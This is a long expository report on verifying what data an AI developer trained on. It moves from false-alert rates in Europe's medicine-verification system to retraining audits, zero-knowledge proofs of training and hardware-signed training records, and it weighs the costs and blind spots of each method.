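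Even one true alert in 16 is probably far too optimistic an estimate. It would mean about 700,000 true alerts a year, which is very hard to reconcile with 11 confirmed cases in five years. A case can involve many packs, so suppose each involved 1,000 and a pharmacist or wholesaler scanned every one. That would make 11,000 true alerts in five years, or 2,200 a year, and about one alert in 5,000 would be true. If fakes among nationally authorised medicines made the number of true alerts ten times higher, the share would be about one in 500.

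The system has about 145,000 users, most of them pharmacies, and each gets an alert about every five days on average. At one true alert in 5,000, the average user would wait about 65 years to see one. Meeting the 0.05 percent target would raise the share of true alerts to about one in 3,200, but pharmacists would not notice the difference.

The check is quite accurate, wrongly flagging fewer than one scan in a thousand. But fakes are so much rarer than scanning mistakes that false alerts still far outnumber real ones.

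### What false alerts do to pharmacists

PSI's *Falsified Medicines Directive* explains that, under Irish rules, a pharmacy must investigate every alert fully, find the cause and rule out falsification. If each investigation took ten minutes, 11 million alerts would take more than 1.8 million hours a year across Europe.

Some pharmacists told the Commission's researchers that they don't cancel packs' codes when dispensing them, because scanning sets off so many alerts that could be false. The alerts hold up the queue and annoy patients. Hospital pharmacies also complain about having to scan large deliveries one pack at a time. False alerts make the system worse at catching fakes, because every skipped scan leaves an active code in the register, and a fake or resold pack with that code will then pass.

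A pharmacist who does scan can get used to dismissing alerts. PTA IN LOVE's *securPharm* reports that German pharmacies can now mark an alert as false themselves. This saves a lot of pointless correspondence. But although almost all alerts are false, a pharmacist who marked every one as false without checking would also let through the insulin pens.

In Ireland, stricter enforcement does not seem to have made more pharmacists skip the scan. IPU's *FMD in Ireland One Year from the End of Use and Learn* reports that alerts in pharmacies and hospitals fell significantly and scanning increased after the grace period ended in May 2022. Perhaps people fixed their scanners once an alert could stop a sale. The account is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from the Irish operator and doesn't compare Ireland with a country that stayed lenient.

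Operators can also make the alerts more selective. One of the most common causes of false alerts is a pharmacist accidentally cancelling the same pack twice, which in the register looks much like the fraud the system is supposed to catch. TraceLink reports that Finland's operator decided to allow three scans at one location before raising this kind of alert. This removes many false alerts because accidental repeats happen at the same location, and it should still catch most resold packs, since they usually turn up elsewhere. It would miss a pharmacy that bought back its own patients' medicine.

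Spain also plans to use the code to check what pharmacies bill to the national health service. If payment depended on the scan, pharmacists would have a strong reason not to skip it, and a second bill for the same pack would be easy to detect.

### Whether the system keeps fakes out

The Commission thinks the system makes falsification harder and more expensive, which keeps illegal products in illegal channels such as unauthorised websites, where authorities find most fakes. It also thinks the scan data helps investigators detect suspicious packs. Both claims are plausible. A forger can no longer invent serial numbers and needs a supply of codes that are still active.

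The evidence for them is thin, though. All the national authorities that answered the Commission's survey said that their supply chain was already safe before the system existed, and wholesalers and pharmacists agreed. The Commission concluded that it could not yet make a firm assessment. The scan data is also less useful because national authorities can't in practice get a pack's full record from other countries immediately, although under the regulation they should be able to.

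Eleven confirmed cases could mean that the system deters forgers, that there were never many fakes, or that pharmacists miss most of them. The alert figures don't show which explanation is right. Regulators could find out by sending harmless dummy packs with cancelled codes through the supply chain and counting how many pharmacists stop them.

### Flagging rare violations in training data

AI developers would have the same problem with false alerts. Suppose a developer uses a filter to screen a billion documents for text from pirated books. A thousand documents contain such text, and the filter flags all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.08 percent of the rest. Staff would have to review about 801,000 documents, of which about one in 800 is a real violation. At five minutes each, the review would take 67,000 hours, or more than 30 people working for a year.

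A developer will be tempted to make the filter less sensitive or to stop reading its flags. Sending every flag to a regulator wouldn't help much, since a developer that had knowingly used a pirated book could dismiss the flag on it as another false alert. Tests on finished models also produce errors, so they can't simply replace the filter.

To make the review manageable, reviewers could group the flags by source, because one badly labelled website may account for thousands of them, just as one missing upload can account for thousands of alerts about a batch of medicine. They could also run a different test on the flagged documents. If it wrongly confirmed 1 percent of the false flags and missed no real violations, about 8,000 false flags would remain alongside the 1,000 true ones. The second test would help far less if both tests made the same mistakes, such as flagging a book review because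 it contains a long quotation.

Comparing hashes with a list of known pirated files would raise practically no false alerts, but it would miss any slightly altered copy. It is therefore probably sensible for a developer to block exact matches automatically and have people review less certain ones.

A low number of flags can mean that little was checked. A pharmacy that never scans gets no alerts, and neither does a developer that loads a dataset without running it through the filter. A regulator should ask what share of the training data was checked, just as EMVO reports cancellations alongside alerts. It could also add known pirated passages to the data awaiting review, count how many the reviewers find, and then remove any they missed.

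## Proof-of-Training-Data: checking a training record by retraining parts of it

A verifier can test a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of the run and comparing the results. Choi and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name Proof-of-Training-Data. The check should almost always pass an accurate record and fail a false one. It must also cost far less than the training, because a government that repeated every run in full would spend as much on computing as all the developers it supervised combined.

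The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the order in which the developer used it, the code, the settings and a series of checkpoints. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints anyway. The stretch of training between two checkpoints is a segment. The transcript contains each segment's starting checkpoint, data and ending checkpoint, so a verifier can check one segment without repeating the others.

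Proof-of-Learning, a scheme from 2021, used a similar transcript to settle who had trained a model, on the theory that a thief would have the finished weights but not the checkpoints leading up to them. Other researchers soon broke it. Its designers also aimed to stop only cheats who spent less on computing than honest training would cost. A developer that wants to hide its data has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more for a convincing false transcript, so Proof-of-Training-Data has to withstand cheats with bigger budgets. Proof-of-Training-Data fits into a larger plan that Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). An inspector would obtain snapshots of the weights from large training runs, and the developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to each snapshot.

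Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will lie only if it expects not to be caught. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary. The assumption probably fits a large company with investors and regulators to worry about. It fits the owners of Safe Chain less well, since they ignored their own compliance staff.

### Retraining a segment

Call the checkpoint at the start of a segment W₁ and the one at the end W₂. The verifier loads W₁, trains on the declared data with the declared settings, and arrives at weights W₂′. The reproduction error is:

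```
error = ‖W₂′ − W₂‖ ÷ ½ (‖W₂′ − W₁‖ + ‖W₂ − W₁‖)
```

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of weights. The formula divides the gap between the two end points by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2 percent. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen tolerance.

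Some tolerance is necessary because two honest runs rarely produce exactly the same weights. Computers round the result after each addition, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get different totals. The verifier can retrain a segment several times to see how much honest results vary. Honest developers will fail the check if the tolerance is too tight, but a developer can hide undeclared data if it is too loose.

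### Looking for recently learned text

Retraining is too expensive for more than a few segments, so Choi and colleagues wanted a cheaper test that a verifier could run on all of them. They found that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it with a memorisation score for a text *d* and a checkpoint *W*:

```
M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d
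```

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so lower is better. Held-out text is text from the same dataset that the developer keeps out of training. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.2 and the loss on a certain web page is 3.0, the page scores 0.2. If the developer trained on that page in the seventh segment, its score should jump between the sixth and seventh checkpoints. If the developer made up the seventh checkpoint, the score will not jump.

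The verifier can also use these jumps to check whether the developer skipped some of the data it claims to have used. It first finds the jump size that 10 percent of the held-out texts fall below. Suppose only 1 percent of the texts that the developer really trained on fall below that cutoff. If the developer skipped half of the texts on its list, about 10 percent of the skipped texts will fall below the cutoff, as with held-out texts, so the figure for the whole list will be about 5.5 percent. Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives 0.55. Apart from sampling error, the skipped share can't be higher than this ratio, and in this example the true share is 0.5.

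A developer has reasons to overstate what it trained a model on, as well as to understate it. For example, it might claim to have included safety training that it skipped to save money.

### A seed computed from the data

Training programs use random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data. They get these numbers from a seed, and anyone who has the seed can generate the same numbers again. Choi and colleagues require the developer to compute the seed from the hashes of all the documents:

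```
seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)
```

The developer chooses the number *r*, which lets it run several experiments on the same data. A public procedure then turns the seed into the starting weights and the data order. The verifier needs only the hashes to repeat the calculation.

Changing a comma in one document changes the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. The developer therefore cannot claim that the run started from the finished weights. It also cannot easily design a false dataset that leads to those weights, because each change to the data would change the starting weights and the data order again. The verifier uses the memorisation scores to check that the checkpoints match the order set by the seed.

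The seed doesn't help detect E, the novel missing from the hash tree. The developer can compute the seed from the four declared documents, train on them in the right order, and add E between them.

### Trials on small models

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave them 18 segments. They also examined three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights, whose developers had published the checkpoints and the exact data order.

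In the GPT-2 run, the average memorisation score for each segment's text was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment. A 1 percent sample of the data was enough to show the pattern. The pattern was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

The new tests take 1.3 percent as much computing as the training. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on a 1 percent sample of the declared text at two checkpoints. It also measures the loss at one checkpoint on equally large samples of other training text and of held-out text. Each of these four measurements takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text. If the verifier also retrains 10 segments out of 1,000, the total rises to 2.3 percent, or $2.3 million for a run that cost $100 million.

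To test for overstated data, the researchers skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of the text in a segment and compared the results with honest training. The upper limit was close to the truth for the honest segment, and over 20 repetitions it consistently distinguished honest training from skipping even 5 percent of the text. It worked for the two larger Pythia models but was too loose to be useful for the smallest. A high ratio doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the verifier should retrain the segment to find out.

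The researchers also joined the first nine checkpoints of one run to later checkpoints of another, as a developer might to hide its early training data. The weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the text used before it.

Undeclared additions were harder to detect. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more web text to one segment or 5 percent more text of a different kind, computer code. The memorisation test missed both, because a verifier can only score text it knows to try. The additions did change the weights more than usual, so the segment stood out, and retraining it gave a clearly different result. In the first version of the paper, Choi and colleagues concluded that retraining could detect "even small amounts" of added data. In the final version, they limited the claim to additions that were significant or of a different kind.

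These additions were large in absolute terms. One segment of the GPT-2 run held about 490 million tokens, so 5 percent of it is about 25 million tokens, or roughly 180 novels. If a run of 15 trillion tokens had 1,000 segments, 5 percent of one segment would be more than 5,000 novels. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

Liu and Sharma's experiments confirmed that the 2023 statistical tests did not reliably detect added data. Their own software did so reliably by repeating 1 percent of the updates, but they had spread the added data evenly through the run, which is the easiest case for random checks. The software also takes a small fingerprint of the weights at every update, which makes it hard for a developer to swap in other weights between two recorded updates.

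### The odds of retraining the right segment

A verifier who retrains a random selection of segments can calculate the chance of hitting one with hidden data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the exact formula. If a run has *N* segments, *k* of them contain hidden data, and the verifier retrains *s*, then:

```
chance of a hit = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)
```

C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* segments out of *N*. For a run of 1,000 segments, the formula gives:

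| Segments with hidden data | Chance of a hit if the verifier retrains 10 | Segments to retrain for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 9 |
| 100 | 65% | 29 |
| 10 | 10% | 258 |
| 1 | 1% | 950 |

Retraining 10 segments is enough to deter a developer from hiding data throughout the run. To find data hidden in only 10 segments, the verifier would have to repeat about a quarter of the training, and to find data hidden in a single segment, nearly all of it. A 10 percent chance of discovery may not deter anyone unless the penalty is severe. At that chance, the AI Act's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would cost the developer 0.3 percent of turnover on average.

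The figures also depend on the verifier recognising hidden data after retraining the right segment. The verifier could still miss a few hundred pages of it if the comparison tolerates small differences.

The developer must not know in advance which segments the verifier will choose. In Xia and colleagues' design, the developer first seals the whole record with hashes, and random numbers that a public source releases later determine the selection. In their prototype, the auditor draws the random numbers instead.

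Checking odd-looking segments first seems to help against some kinds of cheating but not others. Xia and colleagues tested this on the fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights, ranking the training steps by how unusual the reported losses and weight changes were. The most unusual group included 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate, the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights, but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. In a further test on a smaller model, checking odd steps first took 49 and 67 percent less time than purely random selection in two cases of altered learning rates, but 38 percent more time in an audit aimed at skipped updates. To decide how many steps to check, they also had to know which kind of cheating to expect, which a real auditor doesn't know.

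The reported losses also come from the developer, who can make them up. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this on very small models of 100,000 to 500,000 weights. When a cheat skipped the training and submitted genuine statistics copied from elsewhere, none of the paper's statistical detectors could tell the record from an honest one. Only repeating parts of the run exposed the cheating. The memorisation test is less affected, because the verifier calculates its scores from the checkpoints. But the result is still a good reason to retrain some parts of the run, chosen purely at random, in every audit.

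### Runs that repeat exactly

If a verifier could repeat a segment bit for bit, the comparison would need no tolerance. A single undeclared page in that segment would almost certainly change the weights, and the comparison would fail. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in optimised training, because different chips and programs add and round numbers differently. Several groups have since shown that it is possible, with overhead that varies widely.

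The most thorough attempt is by the company Gensyn. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.6 billion weights, trained on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn wrote its own versions of the basic mathematical operations, which add numbers in a fixed order and round them the same way on every supported machine. Anyone can download the data and a checkpoint, repeat a training step on an ordinary graphics card or an Apple computer, and compare the result with the step's published hash. The training took 28 days on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips, about five times as long as with normal optimised software.

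Exact comparison doesn't change the odds in the table. A verifier who checks 10 segments out of 1,000 will still miss a page hidden in one of the other 990. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check different steps until they have covered the whole run. At the speeds they report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and nearly two and a half years for all 80,957 steps, so about 900 H100s could finish in a day. Checking the whole run would take about as much computation as the original training. A dishonest developer could pose as some of the volunteers, so other people would have to repeat a sample of the volunteers' checks.

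If the volunteers check every step, they can rule out undeclared data in the training run, which Choi and colleagues' tests can't do. They could confirm, for example, that two-thirds of OPEN-1B's data came from DCLM-Baseline, a public collection of web pages, but they still wouldn't know who owns the pages.

Exact reproducibility can require much less than a fivefold overhead, which is hard to imagine for a commercial model. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on chips from both AMD and NVIDIA and got identical weights after 200 steps. With the chipmakers' standard software, the losses on the two kinds of chip differed from the first step onward, by up to 20 percent. In tests on AMD chips, their method made training 12 to 61 percent slower than the same low-precision training without exact results. The comparison between chipmakers covered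 only about 800,000 tokens per run and used at most four chips at a time, so it is weak evidence for how the method would work on a cluster of thousands.

Rhyner and colleagues also list a slowdown of only 2 percent for Megatron Core, a widely used training library that repeats a run exactly if the hardware and the division of work among the chips stay the same. A verifier with access to the developer's own cluster could therefore get exact comparisons with little slowdown, while one who wants to use other machines has to ask the developer to accept a larger one.

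Developers may want exact repetition for their own reasons. *OpGuard*, by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, compares training runs bit by bit to find software bugs and faulty hardware, which can corrupt a run for weeks before anyone notices. The team includes engineers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A regulator would be asking much less of a developer that already has such tools for debugging.

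Exact repetition also works for fine-tuning larger models. Xia and colleagues exactly repeated 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Their method trains only a small set of added weights, so it took much less computation than pretraining a model of that size.

### Reinforcement learning, big clusters and secret data

The 2023 method doesn't cover reinforcement learning because the developer has to compute the seed from the training data before training begins, when much of that data doesn't exist yet. This is a serious gap, since current models get a good deal of their ability from reinforcement learning.

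Exact repetition may help here too. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, a documentation page for software that runs language models, gives settings for repeating a reinforcement learning run bit for bit and includes a script for a model with half a billion weights. If a verifier can regenerate the model's attempts exactly, the developer could commit to the tasks, the grader and the starting weights instead of the finished data. Regenerating the attempts would be harder for a model that learned by browsing the web, since the pages may have changed by the time of the audit. The developer would have to save what the model saw, and the verifier would have to trust that copy.

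Another obstacle is the size of the cluster needed to repeat the training. Suppose a developer trained a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips and divided the run into 1,000 equal segments. Repeating 10 of them would occupy a cluster of the same size for about 22 hours. Few regulators will own a cluster that large, and the obvious one to borrow belongs to the developer under investigation.

To reduce the verifier's work, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer repeat the chosen segment on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints. They can keep dividing until a segment is short enough for the verifier to repeat independently. But each division also gives the developer more places to hide undeclared data. If the data was used in only one of the shorter segments, the verifier will probably pick another.

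The verifier also needs to see the data, the code and the weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. xAI went to court to avoid publishing a summary of its training data, so it is unlikely to hand over a full training transcript willingly. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer give the verifier only hashes and bring the full data and weights to a secure cluster for the check.

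Two reports adapt the idea for rival governments, which would have even more to keep secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trust. This could confirm nearly everything about the run, including the model's design, the settings and the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* extends the method to other work that a data centre declares, such as running finished models for customers.

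Both governments, or a company and its regulator, would have to trust the people and machines in that data centre. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for that trust, but producing one for a large model still takes far more computing than repeating a few segments of the training.

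## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier who retrains segments of a run has to see the data, and may still miss the segment that matters. A zero-knowledge proof of training avoids both problems. The developer publishes commitments to its data and weights, then proves that running this procedure on this data, from these starting weights, produces these final weights. The proof covers every step and reveals neither the data nor the weights. A verifier can check it on a laptop, but the developer needs an enormous amount of computing to produce it.

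### One training step

Take a model with a single weight, w = 1, which makes a prediction by multiplying its input by the weight. The developer trains it on one example, with input x = 2 and target y = 3. The model predicts 2, so the squared error, (wx − y)², is 1. The slope of this error with respect to the weight is 2x(wx − y), or −4. Training moves the weight against the slope, and a learning rate of 0.1 sets how far:

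```
new w = w − 0.1 × 2x(wx − y)
      = 1 − 0.1 × (−4)
      = 1.4
```

With the new weight, the model predicts 2.8, which is much closer to 3.

In the proof, the developer shows that it knows values that match the published commitments and satisfy this equation:

```
new w = w − 0.2x(wx − y)
```

The verifier never sees the input of 2 or the target of 3. Even someone who knew both weights couldn't work out the example, because an input of 1 and a target of 3 would also change a weight of 1 to 1.4. For the same reason, the equation would be worthless without the commitment to the data, since a developer that had trained on one example could claim to have used the other.

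To build the proof, the developer encodes every intermediate value of the calculation in polynomials and commits to them. The verifier then tests the equations at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and there are about 2²⁵⁵ points to choose from, so a false calculation has less than one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing. The developer adds random terms to the polynomials to hide the values. For a full run, the developer proves each step this way and uses the final weights of one step as the starting weights of the next.

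These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer multiplies every value by a fixed scale and rounds the result. Without the scale, 1.4 would become 1 and the model would never learn. With a scale of 32,768, the computer stores 1.4 as 45,875, which is precise enough for training but makes the proof take more computation.

### ZkAudit

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, a system with two stages. In the first, the developer commits to each item in the dataset and proves that it trained the model on that data. A public source of random numbers sets the order of the data, because a developer that could choose the order might use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. In the second stage, anyone can propose a question about the hidden data or weights, as long as a computer can calculate the answer.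 The developer calculates the answer privately, then publishes it with a proof that the calculation used the same data and weights as in the first stage.

Suppose the illustrator asks whether her drawings are in the training data. The developer runs software that converts each training image into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for her drawings. The developer then proves to her that no training image came closer than an agreed distance, without revealing anything else about the collection.

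Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on MobileNet v2, a phone-sized image classifier with about 3.5 million weights, and on a simpler film recommender. Proving one training step on one image took 48 to 328 seconds, and each doubling of the scale nearly doubled the time. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. For the film recommender, proving took 3 to 24 seconds per example.

The researchers trained the models in full, but estimated the cost of proving whole runs instead of generating every proof. The cheapest image run that came within 1 percent of normal accuracy would cost $282 to prove. Ordinary fine-tuning of such a small model takes minutes and probably costs less than a dollar. At the highest precision, the rounding lowered accuracy only slightly, for example from 80.4 to 79.7 percent on a set of flower photographs.

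The audits had very different prices:

- Checking whether the recommender ranked a film suspiciously low cost between $0.42 and $10.59, depending on the precision.
- Comparing 1,020 flower photographs with a copyright holder's image cost $108.
- Testing how the recommender would have behaved with different training data cost $8,456, because the developer had to prove the training twice.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare the last figure with the $13 million that a large American company pays on average for a financial audit. This comparison is too favorable because the model is far smaller than a large company's main product. The copyright check costs about ten cents an image, so checking a billion-image collection for one illustrator would cost about $100 million. A developer could probably save most of this by proving the numerical descriptions once and reusing them for later questions.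 A sorted hash tree can check for exact copies at almost no cost.

ZkAudit also requires some trust in people. Its proofs use a file of random numbers that more than 75 participants helped generate, and they could forge proofs only if all of them had colluded. The system hides the model's weights but not its architecture, which large developers also keep secret.

### Licences, quotas and stolen bank records

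A proof that a model came from a committed dataset doesn't show that the dataset followed any rules. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, from October 2025, adds the rules to the proof. Each entry in its hash tree contains a training example, its source, its licence and the version of the software that cleaned it. Before training, the developer also commits to a rulebook, which lists the permitted licences and can cap certain kinds of data. For example, it might limit medical text to 5 percent of each pass through the data. If the developer uses an example with a forbidden licence, or too much medical text, it can't produce a valid proof.

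The system proves LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small added matrices called adapters. With the smaller of the two adapter sizes in the main results, each step took about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps would take 47 hours if the developer proved them one after another. Four graphics cards combined 10,000 step proofs into one in under nine minutes. The final proof was about 4 megabytes, and a laptop checked it in a fifth of a second. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed, as it should. They only simulated the tests with many separate participants and the blockchain checks. They also report the computing requirements by adapter size instead of the size of the underlying model, which makes the results hard to compare with other work.

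*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, Siddharth Sharma's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, considers a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. To prove this, the bank would have to show the records to an auditor, which might break European privacy law. In Sharma's design, the bank commits to its records in advance and the company commits to its training data. The company then proves that it trained the model on that data, and the bank proves for each training record whether it is in the bank's set. The auditor learns which records match without seeing any customer's details.

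If publishers committed to lists of the books they had licensed, an auditor could use the same check to confirm that every book in the training data was on one of the lists. An identical pirated copy of a licensed book would also pass. A stolen record would escape the check if the company changed a single digit, because the altered record would have a different commitment.

Sharma tested the training proofs on linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest statistical models, using up to 256 records with 23 features each. In a separate test with 4,096 records, the check correctly identified whether each record belonged to the bank. Nobody tried to cheat in that test, so it shows that the software works but provides little evidence of how well it resists fraud. Sharma estimates that proving 100 training steps on 30,000 records would take about 10 hours.

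The design also has a serious gap, which Sharma acknowledges in the thesis. The company makes one set of commitments for the training proof and another for the comparison with the bank's records, and nothing forces the two sets to contain the same data. The company could train on the stolen records and submit harmless ones for comparison. Sharma suggests opening the same random entry in both sets and checking that the two match, but has not yet built this.

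### A design for frontier training

In June 2026, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposed a way to apply these proofs to the largest models. It cites an estimate from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a conventional proof would need about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that ratio, a proof for a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

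Their design avoids most of this by proving only random samples. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the architecture before training begins. During training, its chips hash the results of intermediate calculations and publish the hashes. A device that the auditor controls records hashes of the traffic between the machines, so the developer can't make up a training run. The auditor then picks a step and asks for a proof that its calculations were correct.

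Even within that step, the proof covers only 4,605 results, which the auditor picks at random from the millions produced by multiplying two large tables of numbers. If 1 percent of the results were wrong, the chance that the sample would miss all the wrong ones would be 0.99 to the power of 4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. The proof also follows the rounding that the chips do, so developers wouldn't have to train with scaled whole numbers as they do in ZkAudit.

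Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the costs for Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024 with 405 billion weights:

- The developer's training costs would rise by 2 to 10 percent, mostly because its chips would have to add numbers in a fixed order.
- A proof of one whole step, with sampling, would take 1,024 chips about seven hours and cost $14,000.
- A programme of about 10,600 checks, only ten of them covering a whole step, would cost $326,000.

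They measured only the slowdown from the fixed order of addition, which was 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips, and calculated the rest. At the prices they used, proving all 100,000 steps of a run with sampling would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. Proving every operation in a single step without sampling would cost about $3 billion.

Like retraining checks, sampled proofs can miss small additions to the training data. If a developer added 10 percent more data than it declared and spread it through the run, 49 random checks of the input would have a 99 percent chance of exposing it. But if a pirated novel entered at only one step out of 100,000, the ten whole-step proofs would have one chance in 10,000 of covering that step. Most of the smaller checks wouldn't help, because they test whether the chips multiplied correctly, which doesn't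 depend on the text. Unlike retraining, the proofs don't require the auditor to have a cluster or access to the developer's secrets.

Honest developers could also fail an audit because of hardware faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect these to corrupt between 100 and 1,000 calculations in a run of this size, and an auditor can't tell one such error from tampering. The design also leaves out three things that many leading models need: reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and a mixture-of-experts architecture, which sends each piece of text through only some of the model's weights.

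They expect a working prototype within about three years. That seems optimistic, because the plan depends on proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates the slopes, with the chips' own arithmetic. They write that nobody has done this for a model with even a million weights, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the system.

### The largest proofs so far

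Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also list earlier systems. One of them, VeriLoRA, proved a fine-tuning step for a language model with 13 billion weights, but only for the adapters. The proofs so far cover very different amounts of work:

| System | What the developer proves in one step | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 24 weights, 256 records | 3 seconds |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | An image classifier, one image | 48 to 328 seconds |
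| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapters in a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | Adapters in a model with 13 billion weights | About 250 seconds |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | All of Llama 3.1, with sampling | 7 hours on 1,024 chips (estimate) |

Among the models on their list whose training updates all the weights, the largest have tens of millions of weights, and the proofs cover single steps or examples. Llama 3.1 is about 10,000 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of steps. Nobody seems to have produced a complete proof for a language model trained from scratch. The largest complete run with a proof is probably the one in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, but it covers only the adapters.

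Some researchers have stopped trying to prove the training itself. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), published in October, says this takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. In its method, the developer commits to the finished weights and proves how well they predict certain texts. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations took 131 seconds on a text of 512 tokens, regardless of how long the training had lasted. An auditor could use this to look for signs of memorisation without seeing the weights. But if the model predicts a novel well, that is only statistical evidence that the developer trained on it, and the method can't show what else was in the data.

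### What a perfect proof leaves open

Neither a hash nor a perfect proof of training can show whether a novel was pirated or licensed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* proves that every example was labelled with a permitted licence, but the developer may have written the labels itself. ZkAudit doesn't protect against someone tampering with the data before the developer commits to it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose adding proofs that the data came from a particular database and that the developer prepared it correctly. The proof of preparation is needed because models train on processed text. If the proof starts from the processed version, the developer could show an auditor one set of documents and train on another.

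Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a proof of origin can show that software fetched a weather report from a certain website, but not that the report is right. Similarly, a developer could prove that it downloaded a novel from a certain site, but someone would still have to find out whether the site had the right to offer it.

Some questions can't go into a proof. No program can calculate whether a text is copyrighted, because that depends on who wrote it, when, and what they signed. ZkAudit checks for similarity instead, which a computer can calculate, but somebody has to choose the software and the threshold. A threshold that is too strict will miss cropped or recoloured copies of a drawing, while one that is too loose will give the illustrator false matches with other people's work. Developers can also refuse a question that would reveal too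 much. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues give the extreme example of an audit that prints out the training data.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose running a public classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, on a random sample of the data. This can support a claim that forbidden material is rare, but not a claim that there is none. Even if the classifier made no mistakes and found nothing in 10,000 documents sampled from a collection of a billion, up to about 300,000 forbidden documents could remain, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

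The starting weights can also carry undeclared data. If a developer uses licensed text to fine-tune a model that someone else trained on pirated books, a proof of the fine-tuning will correctly show only the licensed text. ZkAudit lets a run begin from random weights or a public model, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* requires a public one. Anyone can download a public model, but downloading it doesn't show what it was trained on. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want to begin with pretraining, since every later version of a model inherits the pretrained weights. The developer would also have to prove that the initial weights were random. Otherwise it could train a model in secret, commit to the result as the starting point, and prove only what came afterwards.

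Finally, the company could prove the training of one model and serve another. ZkAudit's second stage addresses this by letting the company prove that an answer came from weights with the published hash. For a model with 13 billion weights, the fastest system that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list needs up to 15 minutes for each pass through the model, which is far too long to prove every chatbot reply. A customer could instead pick a few replies at random after receiving them and ask for proofs of those. The company would risk being caught each time it used the wrong model, and most customers would never have to wait for a proof.

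## Hardware-signed records of training

A trusted execution environment can produce a signed record of an entire training run. On a single machine, this adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to the training time, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires many times as much computation as the training itself. But the verifier has to trust the companies that make the processors and whoever has custody of the machines.

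### From the program to the signature

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, built such a system from an Intel server processor and an H100, one of NVIDIA's data-centre graphics chips. Training a model on it works roughly like this:

1. The processor hashes the software that will run in its protected area, including the training program, and starts it. The machine's other software can't read or change anything in that area.
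2. The protected software gets a signed report from the graphics chip, which shows that the chip is genuine and in its own protected mode. An encrypted link connects the two.
3. The program hashes the model's design, the settings and the training data as it loads them.
4. It trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
5. The processor puts the hashes into a report, along with a fresh number from whoever asked for it, so that the developer can't reuse an old report.
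6. A signing program made by Intel signs the report with a key that should never leave the protected hardware.
7. The verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificates, and compares the hashes with those of the program, data and weights she expects.

Training data is often too big for the protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner can change it. If the program hashed the data only once, at the start, the owner could swap the files afterwards. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record when the program reads it. The program reads the records in random order, so the researchers combine the hashes by multiplication, which gives the same result in any order.

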